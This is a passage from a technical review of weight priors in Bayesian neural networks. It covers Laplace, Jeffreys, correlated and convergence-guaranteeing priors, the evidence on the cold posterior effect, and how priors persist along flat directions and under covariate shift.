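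Such combinations make similar predictions for new inputs that resemble the training data. Their predictions can differ for inputs that are much longer than a training input or point in a similar direction to one, so the ambiguity matters most for extrapolation.

De Araújo and Gonçalves report stable parameter estimates across simulations and real datasets, but this is weak evidence that the method recovers the true values. The simulated fits started from the values that generated the data. The estimate of w was 0.512 in a simulation with 80 inputs, and also in the real datasets on song release years and superconductor properties. An optimiser that barely moved from its starting point would produce similarly stable estimates.

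### A different shape for each weight

Another option is to replace the Gaussian. *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior* (Peter Williams, 1994; not the Williams of *Computing with Infinite Networks*) derives an alternative from sign symmetry. In a tanh network without direct connections from input to output, this symmetry covers every weight, so the prior should depend only on |w|. Among distributions for a non-negative quantity with a given mean, the exponential has the highest entropy and in that sense assumes the least. Giving |w| an exponential distribution and w a random sign produces the Laplace density, (λ/2)e^(−λ|w|).

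This density and the Gaussian both depend only on |w|, so both satisfy sign symmetry. They differ because this density comes from fixing the mean of |w| instead of the mean of w², and sign symmetry is no reason to prefer either constraint.

In the single best weight setting, a Laplace prior sets a weight to exactly zero unless the training error is sensitive enough to it. Training therefore removes unnecessary connections automatically, whereas a Gaussian prior only makes their weights small. But random draws from a Laplace distribution contain no exact zeros, so this pruning does not carry over to the induced prior over functions.

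In a wide network, the shape of the weight distribution matters even less. De Araújo and Gonçalves state the infinite-width limit for any independent zero-mean weights with finite variance. Laplace outgoing weights therefore give the same Gaussian process as Gaussian ones with the same variance. The two differ slightly at finite width. In the linear network with 100 hidden units, Laplace outgoing weights raise the kurtosis of the slope from 3.06 to 3.15. Only a shape with infinite variance, such as Neal's Cauchy weights, would change the limit.

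Peter Williams applies no penalty to biases, because shifting the inputs shifts the biases too. This corresponds to a uniform prior over all real numbers. That prior has infinite total mass, so one cannot draw functions from it, and a prior-predictive check is impossible.

The same difficulty affects priors that statisticians designed to express ignorance. A flat prior on the weights is no longer flat if someone describes the same network with different parameters, such as the logarithms of the weights. The Jeffreys prior avoids this. Its density is

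p(w) ∝ √det I(w),

where the Fisher information matrix I(w) measures how quickly the distribution of the data changes as the weights move. Any smooth one-to-one change of parameters gives the same prior.

Herbert Lee's *Priors for Neural Networks* derives the Jeffreys prior for a network with one hidden layer of logistic units. The Fisher information matrix is computed from the derivatives of the outputs at the training inputs, so the prior depends on those inputs. If two units have the same incoming weights, or if an outgoing weight is zero, the matrix's determinant is zero. The Jeffreys density is therefore zero at the redundant weight settings that make simple functions more probable under a Gaussian prior.

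Lee also shows that the flat and Jeffreys priors both give a posterior with infinite total mass, because the likelihood stays above a positive constant in some infinite regions of weight space. Limiting the size of the weights fixes this, but the limit then affects the functions the prior implies. Under a flat prior between −1,000 and 1,000, 99% of the incoming weights are larger than 10 in absolute value, so with standardised inputs most logistic units behave like step functions.

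In an example with ozone measurements over a year, Lee found that a Gaussian weight-decay prior gave a very smooth curve, while the flat and Jeffreys priors gave curves with more bumps. But changing the variance of the Gaussian prior could give anything from a constant to the flat prior's curve. The variance can therefore matter as much as the choice among these priors.

### Correlated weights

A prior with dependence between weights can express patterns that separate variances cannot. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for such patterns in trained networks in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*. They trained several networks by SGD without weight decay, so that no prior would influence the weights.

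In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution matched them fairly well. In a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the tails were heavy in the early layers and nearly Gaussian in the later ones. In convolutional networks, neighbouring weights within a 3 × 3 filter were strongly correlated. Fortuin and colleagues turned these observations into Laplace, Student-t and correlated Gaussian priors. The Student-t distribution resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails, which a further parameter controls. In the correlated prior, two weights in the same filter have covariance

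σ² exp(−d/λ),

where d is the distance between their positions, σ = λ = 1, and weights in different filters are independent. Adjacent weights then have a correlation of 0.37, and weights in opposite corners have a correlation of 0.06.

When a random filter is applied to a uniform patch of nine pixels, all equal to 1, the variance of the response is 9 with independent weights and about 25 with correlated ones. For a checkerboard patch of 1s and −1s, it is again 9 with independent weights but only about 4 with correlated ones. The correlated prior therefore makes a network respond more strongly to smooth areas than to pixel-level noise. Fortuin and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, in the limit of infinitely many filters, using the same filters at every position in the image makes a difference with correlated weights but not with independent ones.

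Trained weights are an imperfect guide to a prior, however, because they reflect the training method and the starting values as well as the data. A pooled histogram can also have heavy tails because different units have different variances, even if each unit's weights are Gaussian. Fortuin and colleagues note that their method cannot detect structured correlations between hidden channels, because the order of the units is arbitrary. They acknowledge some risk of overfitting, but they took only the general form of the priors from the trained weights and did not fit the priors' parameters directly.

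### Constraints on the hidden units

Some constraints aim to remove equivalent weight settings instead of changing the functions. *On Symmetries in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that permutations of the hidden units cause little trouble for ordinary training, which needs only one of the equivalent solutions, but complicate approximations to the posterior. A common idea is to fix the order of the hidden units, for example by requiring their biases to satisfy a₁ < a₂ < … < a_M.

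Whether ordering the hidden units by bias changes the induced prior depends on how the modeller imposes the order. Sorting independent Gaussian units by bias has no effect on the prior. Drawing the first bias from N(0, 1) and adding a random positive gap for each further unit also puts the biases in order, but it produces very different functions. If each gap is the absolute value of a standard normal number, the average gap is about 0.8, and the last of 100 biases averages about 80. With N(0, 1) incoming weights and inputs between −1 and 1, about nine tenths of the tanh units then return almost exactly 1 for every input.

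### Priors that guarantee convergence

A modeller with no particular beliefs about the function might settle for a prior that lets the network learn any function in a broad class efficiently. Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026), in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, prove that such priors exist for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assume n noisy observations of a function f₀ of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, that satisfies

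|f₀(x) − f₀(x′)| ≤ M · |x − x′|^β, with β between 0 and 1.

Smaller values of β allow rougher functions. The prior draws the width k at random and then the weights. It must not make large widths too improbable. Probabilities of 2^(−k) meet this condition, but ones proportional to e^(−k²) do not. The weight distribution must also give enough probability to a small region around the weights of each accurate approximating network.

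Under these conditions, the average squared error is at most of order

(ln n / n)^(2β/(2β + d)).

If the inputs are spread reasonably evenly, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than the logarithmic factor. The same prior works for every n, β and M, whereas in earlier results part of the prior had to change with the amount of data.

Three families of weight distribution meet the conditions. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on the functions |sin 2πx|^β with 4,096 observations, using a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom to represent the third family.

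| Weight prior at width k | Outgoing weights | Incoming weights and biases | Squared error, β = ½ | Squared error, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Variance k^(3/d) | Variance 1 | 0.0060 | 0.0041 |
| Uniform | Range grows with k | Between −2 and 2 | 0.0072 | 0.0047 |
| Student-t | Same at every width | Same at every width | 0.0068 | 0.0042 |

In the Gaussian version, the variance of the outgoing weights grows with the width, whereas in Neal's scaling it shrinks. The larger variance allows for approximating networks with very large outgoing weights. With one input and 64 units, the condition covers weights as large as 2,048. The density at 2,048 is about e^(−2,100,000) times its peak under N(0, 1) and e^(−8) times its peak under N(0, 64³). Outgoing weights with variance 1 therefore fail the condition. They might still lead to good convergence, since Nguyen and colleagues prove only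 that their conditions are sufficient. Student-t weights need no rescaling because their heavy tails already make large values probable enough.

A prior with this guarantee can still fail a prior-predictive check. With one input and k units, the output at x = 0 has a standard deviation of k²/√2 under the Gaussian version. This is 0.7 for one unit, 18 for five and about 2,900 for 64, although both test functions lie between 0 and 1. Large widths are rare under the geometric distribution, but one draw in 16 has at least five units.

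The guarantee controls how much probability the prior gives to the neighbourhood of each possible target, but it does little to constrain where the rest goes. Suppose a modeller mixes a prior that meets the conditions with an absurd one, which gets 99.9% of the probability. The neighbourhood of each target keeps at least a thousandth of its former probability, which is enough for the same rate of convergence. With few observations, however, the predictions could be very different.

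The theorem also requires some changes to the ordinary Bayesian calculation. Nguyen and colleagues raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, the opposite of a cold posterior. They also cut off the sampled functions at a level estimated from the data. The theorem does not guarantee reliable uncertainty estimates. In the example fits with 1,024 and 4,096 observations, none of the 95% intervals contained the true value at the sharp dip in the middle of the function.

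The rate is slow when there are many inputs. If β = 1 and we ignore the logarithm, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as many observations with one input, 64 times as many with ten inputs, and about 2,000 times as many with twenty.

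## Whether a poor prior makes poor predictions

A prior that fails a prior-predictive check may still lead to good predictions, because training data can rule out the implausible functions. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on the cold posterior effect, in which Bayesian neural networks tend to predict better when the posterior is artificially sharpened. Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the Gaussian prior causes the effect, while other researchers attribute it to the likelihood or to approximations in computing the posterior.

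### Why the ordinary posterior should predict best

A temperature T changes the posterior to

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T).

A temperature of T = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and lower temperatures give a cold posterior. Cooling to T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. Suppose an unknown number has the prior N(0, 1), and one measurement with noise variance 1 gives the value 1. The posterior is N(0.5, 0.5), and cooling it to T = 0.1 gives N(0.5, 0.05), which has the same peak but a tenth of the variance. Some methods cool only the likelihood, which here gives N(0.91, 0.09). With Gaussian weight priors, the two versions differ only in the prior variance, so a search over temperature and prior variance covers both.

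If the true weights came from the prior and the labels from the likelihood, the Bayesian prediction would be the exact probability of the next label given the training data, and no other prediction could do better on average. For example, if the probability of "cat" is 70%, predicting 70% gives an average cross-entropy of 0.61, while an overconfident 90% gives 0.76. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this with data from small random ReLU networks, where a temperature of T = 1 worked best.

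If cooling consistently improves predictions, the prior, the likelihood or the calculation is wrong. Any of them can still be wrong when cooling doesn't help. For example, Grünwald and colleagues studied misspecified linear models in which a temperature above 1 works better.

### The effect in large networks

Wenzel and colleagues sampled the posterior of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 under an N(0, I) prior. At T = 1, the averaged prediction was worse than a single SGD-trained network's. Accuracy and cross-entropy improved markedly below T = 0.1, and the average beat the single network even at T = 0.0001. They also trained a text classifier with convolutional and recurrent layers on 20,000 film reviews, and it did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

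They found little sign that the sampler caused the effect. It computes each step from a small batch of examples, which adds noise, but T < 1 remained best for every batch size they tried. In small networks, its results agreed with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which is more accurate but needs much more computation. Their analysis also indicated that averaging more sampled networks would not remove the effect.

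Two further experiments seemed to show that the prior was at fault. Changing its variance did not remove the effect in ResNet-20, and a variance of 0.001 gave poor results at every temperature. In fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the best temperature fell as the networks became deeper or wider. This fits the hypothesis that Gaussian priors become more harmful in larger networks, where the data determine a smaller share of the weights. However, Wenzel and colleagues used data augmentation in their CIFAR-10 experiments, training on randomly flipped and shifted versions of the photographs, so neither experiment separates the effect of the prior from that of augmentation.

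### Data augmentation

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on networks of this size without data augmentation. HMC simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the log posterior, then accepts or rejects its end point. Each CIFAR-10 sample took about 70,000 steps, each using all 40,960 training images. The whole run needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

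At T = 1, HMC reached an accuracy of 89.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.4% for a single SGD network and 88.5% for an average of 50 such networks. On the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues also tested five other temperatures between 0.03 and 10, and T = 1 gave better accuracy and likelihood than any of them. They did not vary the temperature of HMC on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 result shows only that the ordinary posterior predicts well. They also cannot guarantee that HMC explored the whole posterior. Separate runs agreed closely on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but not on all the weights.

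To find out why their results differed from those of Wenzel and colleagues, they ran that team's code on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation. They also compared batch normalisation, which makes training examples depend on one another, with filter response normalisation, which does not.

| | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy, T = 1 | Cross-entropy, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
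| Batch normalisation, augmented | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Filter response normalisation, augmented | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Batch normalisation, not augmented | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Filter response normalisation, not augmented | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Cooling helped only when the data were augmented, and the most accurate network used both cooling and augmentation. Switching off augmentation therefore removes the benefit of cooling but doesn't give the best predictions. With batch normalisation, augmentation raised accuracy by only half a percentage point at T = 1 but by almost six points at T = 0.1.

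A likely reason is that this procedure gives the augmented images too little weight. The sampler uses a new version of each photograph on every pass, but all versions together get the weight of one photograph. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for one version and 0.4 for another, together they contribute the geometric mean, 0.6, whereas two separate photographs would contribute 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Counting every version in full would give them too much weight, because versions of one photograph are not independent.

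Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, confirmed that T = 1 is close to optimal for ResNet-20 without augmentation, both on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They used N(0, 1) weights, which had failed the prior-predictive check on CIFAR-10. Despite that failure, cooling did little to improve predictions when the network was trained on the full training set. A different prior might still predict better at T = 1, as several did when Tran and colleagues compared priors on a similar network.

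Data augmentation probably does not fully explain the cold posterior effect. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) treats augmentation in a more principled way, and Cheng and colleagues cite it as evidence that the effect can still persist. Wenzel and colleagues did not augment the film reviews, but their result there is weaker evidence. Izmailov and colleagues ran the same code with its default settings and obtained an accuracy of 85.5% at T = 1, compared with 81% in the original study.

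The effect also occurs in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports better performance at lower temperatures in a Bayesian version of deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the future reward of each action. Both the prior and the likelihood in the paper's Deep Sea experiments were Gaussian, and the gain from cooling does not by itself show which of them was wrong.

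### Curated labels

In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, Aitchison (2020) argues that the usual likelihood is wrong because it ignores how people build image datasets. Suppose S people label each photograph independently, and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. If a network gives one labeller's answer "cat" a probability of p, the probability that all S give it is p^S. The correct likelihood is then the usual one raised to the power S, which corresponds to a likelihood temperature of 1/S. With three labellers, the likelihood for one photograph is 3.4 times as high under a network that gives the correct label 90% probability as under one that gives it 60%, instead of 1.5 times.

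Aitchison tested this on Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 people classified each galaxy. One dataset contained the 12,500 galaxies that people agreed on most, and the other contained 12,500 chosen at random. Each had 2,500 galaxies for training. Cooling cut the test error by a factor of about three on the first dataset but by only about 20% on the second. The network and training-set size were the same, so this is good evidence that clear labels increase the benefit of cooling. The 20% reduction on the random galaxies must have another cause.

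A second test used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test photograph. When training used one label per photograph, cooling gave a strong benefit, and using all 50 labels almost removed it. This is weaker support for the theory, because the additional labels would remove most of the benefit whatever the reason the data had too little weight. When all 50 labels agree, their joint likelihood is p^50, the same as one label at a likelihood temperature of 1/50.

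CIFAR-10 and SVHN are both curated, so the result Noci and colleagues obtained without augmentation counts against curation as the main cause of the effect in standard benchmarks. They could still produce the effect artificially by labelling images with copies of a trained network and discarding images on which the copies disagreed, but only when they curated the test images as well as the training images. Strict curation can therefore cause the effect, but the milder curation of real datasets seems insufficient on its own.

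### Smaller training sets

Reducing the amount of data tests the prior more directly. The log-likelihood has one term per training example, but the log-prior appears only once, so the prior has eight times as much relative influence with 4,096 images as with 32,768. Noci and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on random subsets of SVHN in this size range, without augmentation and with the same number of sampling steps. Cooling reduced the test cross-entropy by a larger factor on the smaller subsets. They think this strongly indicates that the prior is at fault, because Aitchison's theory gives the same best temperature for every dataset size.

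But a stronger effect in small samples doesn't prove that the prior is poor, because a wrong likelihood can also produce one, even if the best temperature never changes. Suppose again that an unknown number has the prior N(0, 1), which is correct, but the model assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true value is 0.1. The best likelihood temperature is 0.1 for any number of measurements. Using it reduces the expected squared error by a factor of 3 with one measurement, 1.7 with ten and only 1.08 with a hundred.

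A second experiment by Noci and colleagues largely avoids this ambiguity. They drew points from two clusters centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), each with variance 1 in every direction. The true log-odds of the two classes are 2(x₁ + x₂), so the standard classification likelihood is exactly right once the network learns this linear function. The data were not augmented or curated, and the sampler used all the points at every step. Cooling still helped a network with one hidden layer, especially when there were fewer points. With 32 points, the boundary between the classes looked simpler at T = 0.01 than at T = 1.

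Noci and colleagues suspect that the Gaussian prior gives too much weight to complicated functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that Gaussian weights favour simple functions, but this is compatible with that suspicion, because a prior can favour simple functions over most complicated ones and still tend to produce boundaries with more bends than a straight line. T = 1 is optimal only on average over functions drawn from the prior, so it need not be optimal for a straight boundary, which is a single, unusually simple case.

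### Other weight priors

If the Gaussian prior causes the effect, a better prior should remove it and improve predictions at T = 1. Fortuin and colleagues found this in fully connected networks with 100 units per hidden layer, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Laplace and Student-t priors gave lower test error and cross-entropy than the Gaussian at T = 1, and cooling no longer helped. This is the clearest evidence that the prior causes the effect, because the likelihood and the sampler stayed the same.

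In convolutional networks on the same datasets, all the priors gave similar results at T = 1. Cooling improved predictions under the Gaussian prior but made them worse under the heavy-tailed priors. So the heavy-tailed priors reduced the cold posterior effect without improving predictions at T = 1. The size of the effect is therefore a poor measure of a prior's quality, and test performance at T = 1 matters more.

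For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the prior with correlations inside each filter usually predicted better than the isotropic Gaussian. Its advantage was larger at low temperatures, so it slightly strengthened the cold posterior effect. These networks were trained with data augmentation, and the effect almost disappeared without it. Fortuin and colleagues conclude that a poor prior can cause the effect in fully connected networks, but they draw no strong conclusion for ResNets, where the likelihood or an untested prior could be responsible. In their regression tests, heavy-tailed priors helped little or not at all.

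Izmailov and colleagues found only small differences between prior families when they used HMC on the film reviews.

| Weight prior | Accuracy | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | −0.317 |
| Logistic (heavier tails) | 86.9% | −0.304 |

With 25,000 test reviews, the sampling error of each accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points, so these results barely distinguish the priors. The Gaussian's variance also mattered little over a wide range, although very small variances reduced performance. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that large variances are relatively harmless because the predictions of many sampled networks are averaged. For example, if 80 networks are almost certain that a photograph shows a cat and 20 are almost certain that it shows a dog, their average gives "cat" a reasonable probability of about 80%.

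They take these results as evidence that architecture matters more than the weight prior. The comparison of prior families covers one network and one dataset. All three priors give the weights independent, zero-mean distributions, so the comparison does not test correlated weights or priors on functions. It also provides little evidence about inputs unlike the training data, where accurate Bayesian averaging can do surprisingly badly.

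### The method of approximation

HMC takes too much computation for most practitioners, so Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how much the prior matters with less demanding methods. They compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, using convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They varied the temperature from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, ran each setting three times and used no data augmentation.

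The experiments covered seven methods of three kinds. Two were mean-field variational methods, which approximate the posterior by giving each weight an independent Gaussian. One was the linearised Laplace method. The other four trained several networks together while pushing apart either their weights or their predictions, so that they would not all converge to the same solution.

For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for different priors largely overlapped, and the choice of method mattered much more. Cooling clearly helped the mean-field methods, but its effect on the Laplace method depended on the performance measure. Methods that pushed the networks' weights apart were fairly stable across temperatures, slightly more so than those that pushed their predictions apart. The mean-field methods had the lowest accuracy even at their best temperatures, while the jointly trained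 networks often matched or beat SGD.

Accurate samplers showed no benefit from cooling on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, so the gain for mean-field methods there probably comes from their approximation of the posterior. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Odgers and colleagues showing that mean-field methods can overestimate the variance of predictions and that cooling can partly correct this. Cooling can also help without any approximation. Noci and colleagues point to work by Adlam and colleagues that found a benefit in Gaussian-process regression, where the posterior is exact, when the model overestimates the noise.

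Approximation error can also make a prior seem more harmful as the network grows. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) studies variational approximations for linear networks with one hidden layer. Under its assumptions, the best approximation has no active hidden units once the width exceeds a threshold. All the average weights are then zero, and the predictions return to those of the prior despite the data. Cooling the likelihood reduces the weight of the KL penalty. This collapse to the prior does not explain the results that Wenzel and colleagues obtained by sampling, but it shows why a variational experiment cannot establish that the prior causes poor predictions in wide networks unless the approximation is also checked.

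Cheng and colleagues warn against concluding that priors are unimportant. They kept each prior's scale and other parameters fixed, tested only simple families of priors and had a limited tuning budget. They also chose training settings by validation accuracy, which may not give the best uncertainty estimates. Fortuin and colleagues had already found little sensitivity to the prior with a mean-field method, although heavy tails made a clear difference in their sampling experiments. The two studies are compatible because a crude approximation can hide differences between priors that an accurate sampler would reveal.

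### Confident priors and underfitting

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the cold posterior effect always involves underfitting, meaning that the ordinary posterior does not fit the training data closely enough. Underfitting can result from a prior that favours the wrong functions, a likelihood that assumes too much label noise, or an approximation that stays too close to the prior, so a gain from cooling does not identify the cause.

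In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) tried to correct underfitting by changing only the prior. They first varied the scale of the Gaussian weights in ResNet-20. A larger scale made networks drawn from the prior more confident on CIFAR-10, but the trained networks had low confidence at T = 1 whatever the scale. This helps explain why changing the variance did not remove the cold posterior effect for Wenzel and colleagues.

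Marek and colleagues then added a prior on the network's outputs for the training images. Its density is higher when the network gives some classes a very small probability, but this increase is limited to keep the total probability finite. With data augmentation and T = 1, the prior raised test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, close to the result of a cold posterior. High accuracy on this benchmark therefore doesn't require a temperature below 1.

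The stronger versions of this prior worked only when sampling started from a network that already classified every training image correctly. Individual samples gave the correct class a probability below e⁻¹⁰ for almost 10% of the test images, so their average needed about 200 samples to reach a test likelihood that a cold posterior reached with about 20. Marek and colleagues also left out the factor that converts a density over outputs into a density over weights, so draws from the prior do not follow the distribution the formula seems to specify.

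A second prior shows how closely confidence and temperature are related. For each training image, it multiplies the density by

(largest predicted probability)^(1/T − 1).

If the network's top class is correct and has probability p, this factor times the usual likelihood p is exactly the cold likelihood, p^(1/T). At T = 0.1, the factor makes a 90% prediction about 38 times as probable as a 60% one. Marek and colleagues could not sample from the resulting posterior because it has too many local peaks, but they proved that its likelihood and confidence terms together approach the cold likelihood as T approaches 0.

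The same correction can therefore count as a change to the likelihood or to the prior. Augmentation is similarly ambiguous, since a modeller can treat the altered photographs as extra data or build into the prior the belief that flipping a photograph does not change its label. However, the confidence prior adds one factor per training image, so its influence grows with the dataset, while the influence of a fixed Gaussian weight prior shrinks. The confidence prior's success supports the view that the standard model allows for too much label noise, but it does not show that another fixed distribution over the weights would solve the problem.

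## What the prior still decides after training data arrive

As training data accumulate, a fixed weight prior loses influence only over changes to the weights that affect how well the network fits the data. Along flat directions, where the fit stays the same, the posterior keeps the shape of the prior however large the training set is. Some flat directions come from symmetries, which leave the function unchanged at every input, so the posterior's spread along them does not affect exact predictions. Others leave the outputs unchanged only at the training inputs, and along these the prior still affects predictions at new inputs.

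### Why flat directions keep the prior

If the likelihood is constant along a line in weight space, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the same factor at every point on the line, so the posterior density along the line is proportional to the prior density.

Kobialka and colleagues express this with a Gaussian approximation to the posterior around a weight setting that fits the data well. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights, s² the noise variance in regression, and N(0, τ²I) the prior. The inverse of the approximate posterior covariance is

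H = JᵀJ/s² + I/τ².

The first term comes from the data and the second from the prior. If a small step along a direction v changes none of the training outputs, then Jv = 0, so Hv = v/τ² and H⁻¹v = τ²v. The posterior variance along v is therefore τ², the same as under the prior.

Large networks have many such directions. If a network with 10,000 weights and one output is trained on 1,000 examples, J has 1,000 rows, so its null space has at least 9,000 dimensions.

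The formula is exact only if the outputs are linear in the weights. Otherwise, it can overstate how much the weights can still vary. Suppose precise data show that the slope in the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x is 1, and take τ = 1. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the slope unchanged to first order, so the formula gives a variance of 1 in this direction. But to keep the slope at exactly 1, the weights must stay on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1, and their sum of squares grows as they move along it away from this point. A second-order calculation includes this growth and gives a variance of ½.

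### Weights that look as if no data had arrived

With many hidden units, the posterior of a single weight can be nearly the same as its prior even when the data determine the function completely. One example is a linear network with slope β = Σ uₘvₘ and N(0, 1) priors on all 2M weights, where the data fix the slope at 1. Every weight still has mean zero by symmetry, and Kobialka and colleagues give the covariance between a unit's two weights as β/M. An exact calculation of the variances gives the following values.

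| Hidden units | Posterior variance of each weight | Correlation between a unit's two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With 100 units, the slope's standard deviation is 10 under the prior and zero under the posterior, but each weight's variance changes by only 1%. The data's effect is spread across weak correlations among the weights, so plots of individual weights would not show it.

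ReLU networks with spare units behave similarly. When several copies together compute what one unit could, their shares of its total squared weight follow the Dirichlet law described earlier, with parameters (p + 1)/2 for p inputs. This value comes from counting the weight vectors that point in nearly the same direction as each copy. For a copy of length r, these vectors fill a cross-section proportional to r^p, so longer copies have more of them and very uneven splits are rare. The result depends on this definition of nearness. Measuring only along the surface of equivalent weight settings gives parameters of ½, which make uneven splits common.

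*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* tests the law on data from a ReLU network with five hidden units and five inputs. For a unit split in two, parameters of (p + 1)/2 imply a standard deviation of 0.19 for each share, whereas parameters of ½ would imply 0.35. In posterior samples from networks with up to 40 units, the shares closely matched the law with parameters of (p + 1)/2 for groups of 2 to 14 copies. Each copy's weights also shrink as the number of copies grows. If 16 copies share a weight of 1 equally, each has a weight of 0.25.

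Kobialka and colleagues prove a further result that needs no Gaussian approximation. Let ‖W_l‖² be the sum of squared weights in layer l of a ReLU network without biases, and d_l the number of weights in that layer. If all weights have prior variance τ², then the posterior average of

‖W_l‖² − τ²d_l

is the same for every layer. Under the prior this average is zero. The data can change it, but they must change it equally in all layers, because enlarging any layer by 1% has the same effect on the output. Suppose τ = 1 and the average sum of squares in a layer of 100 weights rises to 130. In a layer of 10,000 weights it must then rise to 10,030. The mean squared weight is 1.3 in the small layer and 1.003 in the large one, so the large layer looks much more like the prior.

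To see these effects in practice, they sampled networks with four hidden layers of 16 units, drawing up to 10 million weight settings from 10,000 separate Markov chains. Weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the prior. Those in the first and last layers often had narrower distributions or several peaks, which the theory partly attributes to the biases. In a smaller network with one hidden layer, the posterior split into distinct, symmetric patterns. The weights of the larger networks still had an intricate pattern of correlations, which shows that the data had influenced them. Predictions from these networks improved only slowly after about 10 to 20 chains, so the chains did not need to reach every equivalent peak of the posterior to predict well.

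Kobialka and colleagues use these findings to defend the isotropic Gaussian. This prior is unchanged by permutations and sign flips, gives higher density to balanced weights than to other rescaled versions of the same network, and makes the posterior predictable in redundant directions. In their benchmarks, sampling had the lowest error on three of four regression datasets. On CIFAR-10, a small residual network reached 82.7% accuracy with sampling, 82.2% as an ensemble of ten trained networks, 78.5% with a Laplace approximation and 71.3% with a mean-field approximation.

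This is good evidence that sampling under an isotropic Gaussian can work, but it comes from comparing methods of computation, not priors. The resemblance between prior and posterior doesn't favour the Gaussian either, because any other prior would also keep its shape wherever the likelihood is constant. The argument shows that a weight prior's effects on the weights can be understood, but critics of the default Gaussian object to its effects on functions.

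### Certain about the function, uncertain about the weights

In the two-unit tanh network from the first section, the leftover uncertainty about the weights does not affect predictions. Suppose unlimited data have revealed the network's function exactly. Eight equally probable weight settings remain, all of which give the same predictions. Across these settings, the first unit's incoming weight is 1.2, −1.2, 0.7 or −0.7, each with probability ¼, so its variance is 0.97, almost the prior's value of 1.

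The simulations in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* show the same pattern with up to 16,384 observations. When the fitted and true networks both had five units, the predictions converged on the true function as the data grew, but the total variance of the weights stayed constant. Restricting the samples to one ordering of the units eliminated this variance.

The study matched hidden units in successive samples by the similarity of their incoming weights to find out whether a chain moves between orderings of the hidden units. On average, a chain changed its ordering less than once. It therefore explored only a small part of the posterior, but this did not reduce its predictive accuracy, because reordering the hidden units does not change the function a network computes.

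The leftover uncertainty can still cause errors in methods that work directly with the weights. Elastic weight consolidation trains a network on a second task while penalising changes to weights that seemed important for the first. In a test where the network had 20 hidden units but the true function needed only five, redundancy inflated the estimated importance about sevenfold. Correcting for it reduced the error on the second task by about 0.125. Tests of whether several chains have converged can fail in a similar way, because chains with different weights may already give identical predictions.

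These theoretical results cover ReLU networks with one hidden layer and assume that a smaller network of the same kind can represent the true function exactly. The splitting law also depends on the Gaussian prior. Deeper networks have further redundancies, and no comparable description of them exists yet.

### When the prior decides predictions for new inputs

The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, with a value of zero. In a fully connected network, the weights on these pixels are multiplied by zero in every training example, so they have no effect on the likelihood. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves that if such a weight is independent of the other weights under the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior.

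Unlike a symmetry, this freedom disappears when the input changes. Suppose the weights have prior variance 1/100, the value in their MNIST experiments, and noise raises 100 formerly black pixels to 1. Each hidden unit then receives an extra random input with standard deviation 0.1 × √100 = 1. This input differs between units and between posterior samples. Ordinary training with weight decay sets the same weights to zero, so these pixels don't affect the trained network's output.

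Averaging over many samples does not remove the disturbance. Positive and negative contributions would cancel in a linear model, but a ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. If the sum was zero before the change, adding zero-mean normal noise with standard deviation 1 raises the unit's average output to 0.40. The average prediction then depends on pixels that the training data gave no information about.

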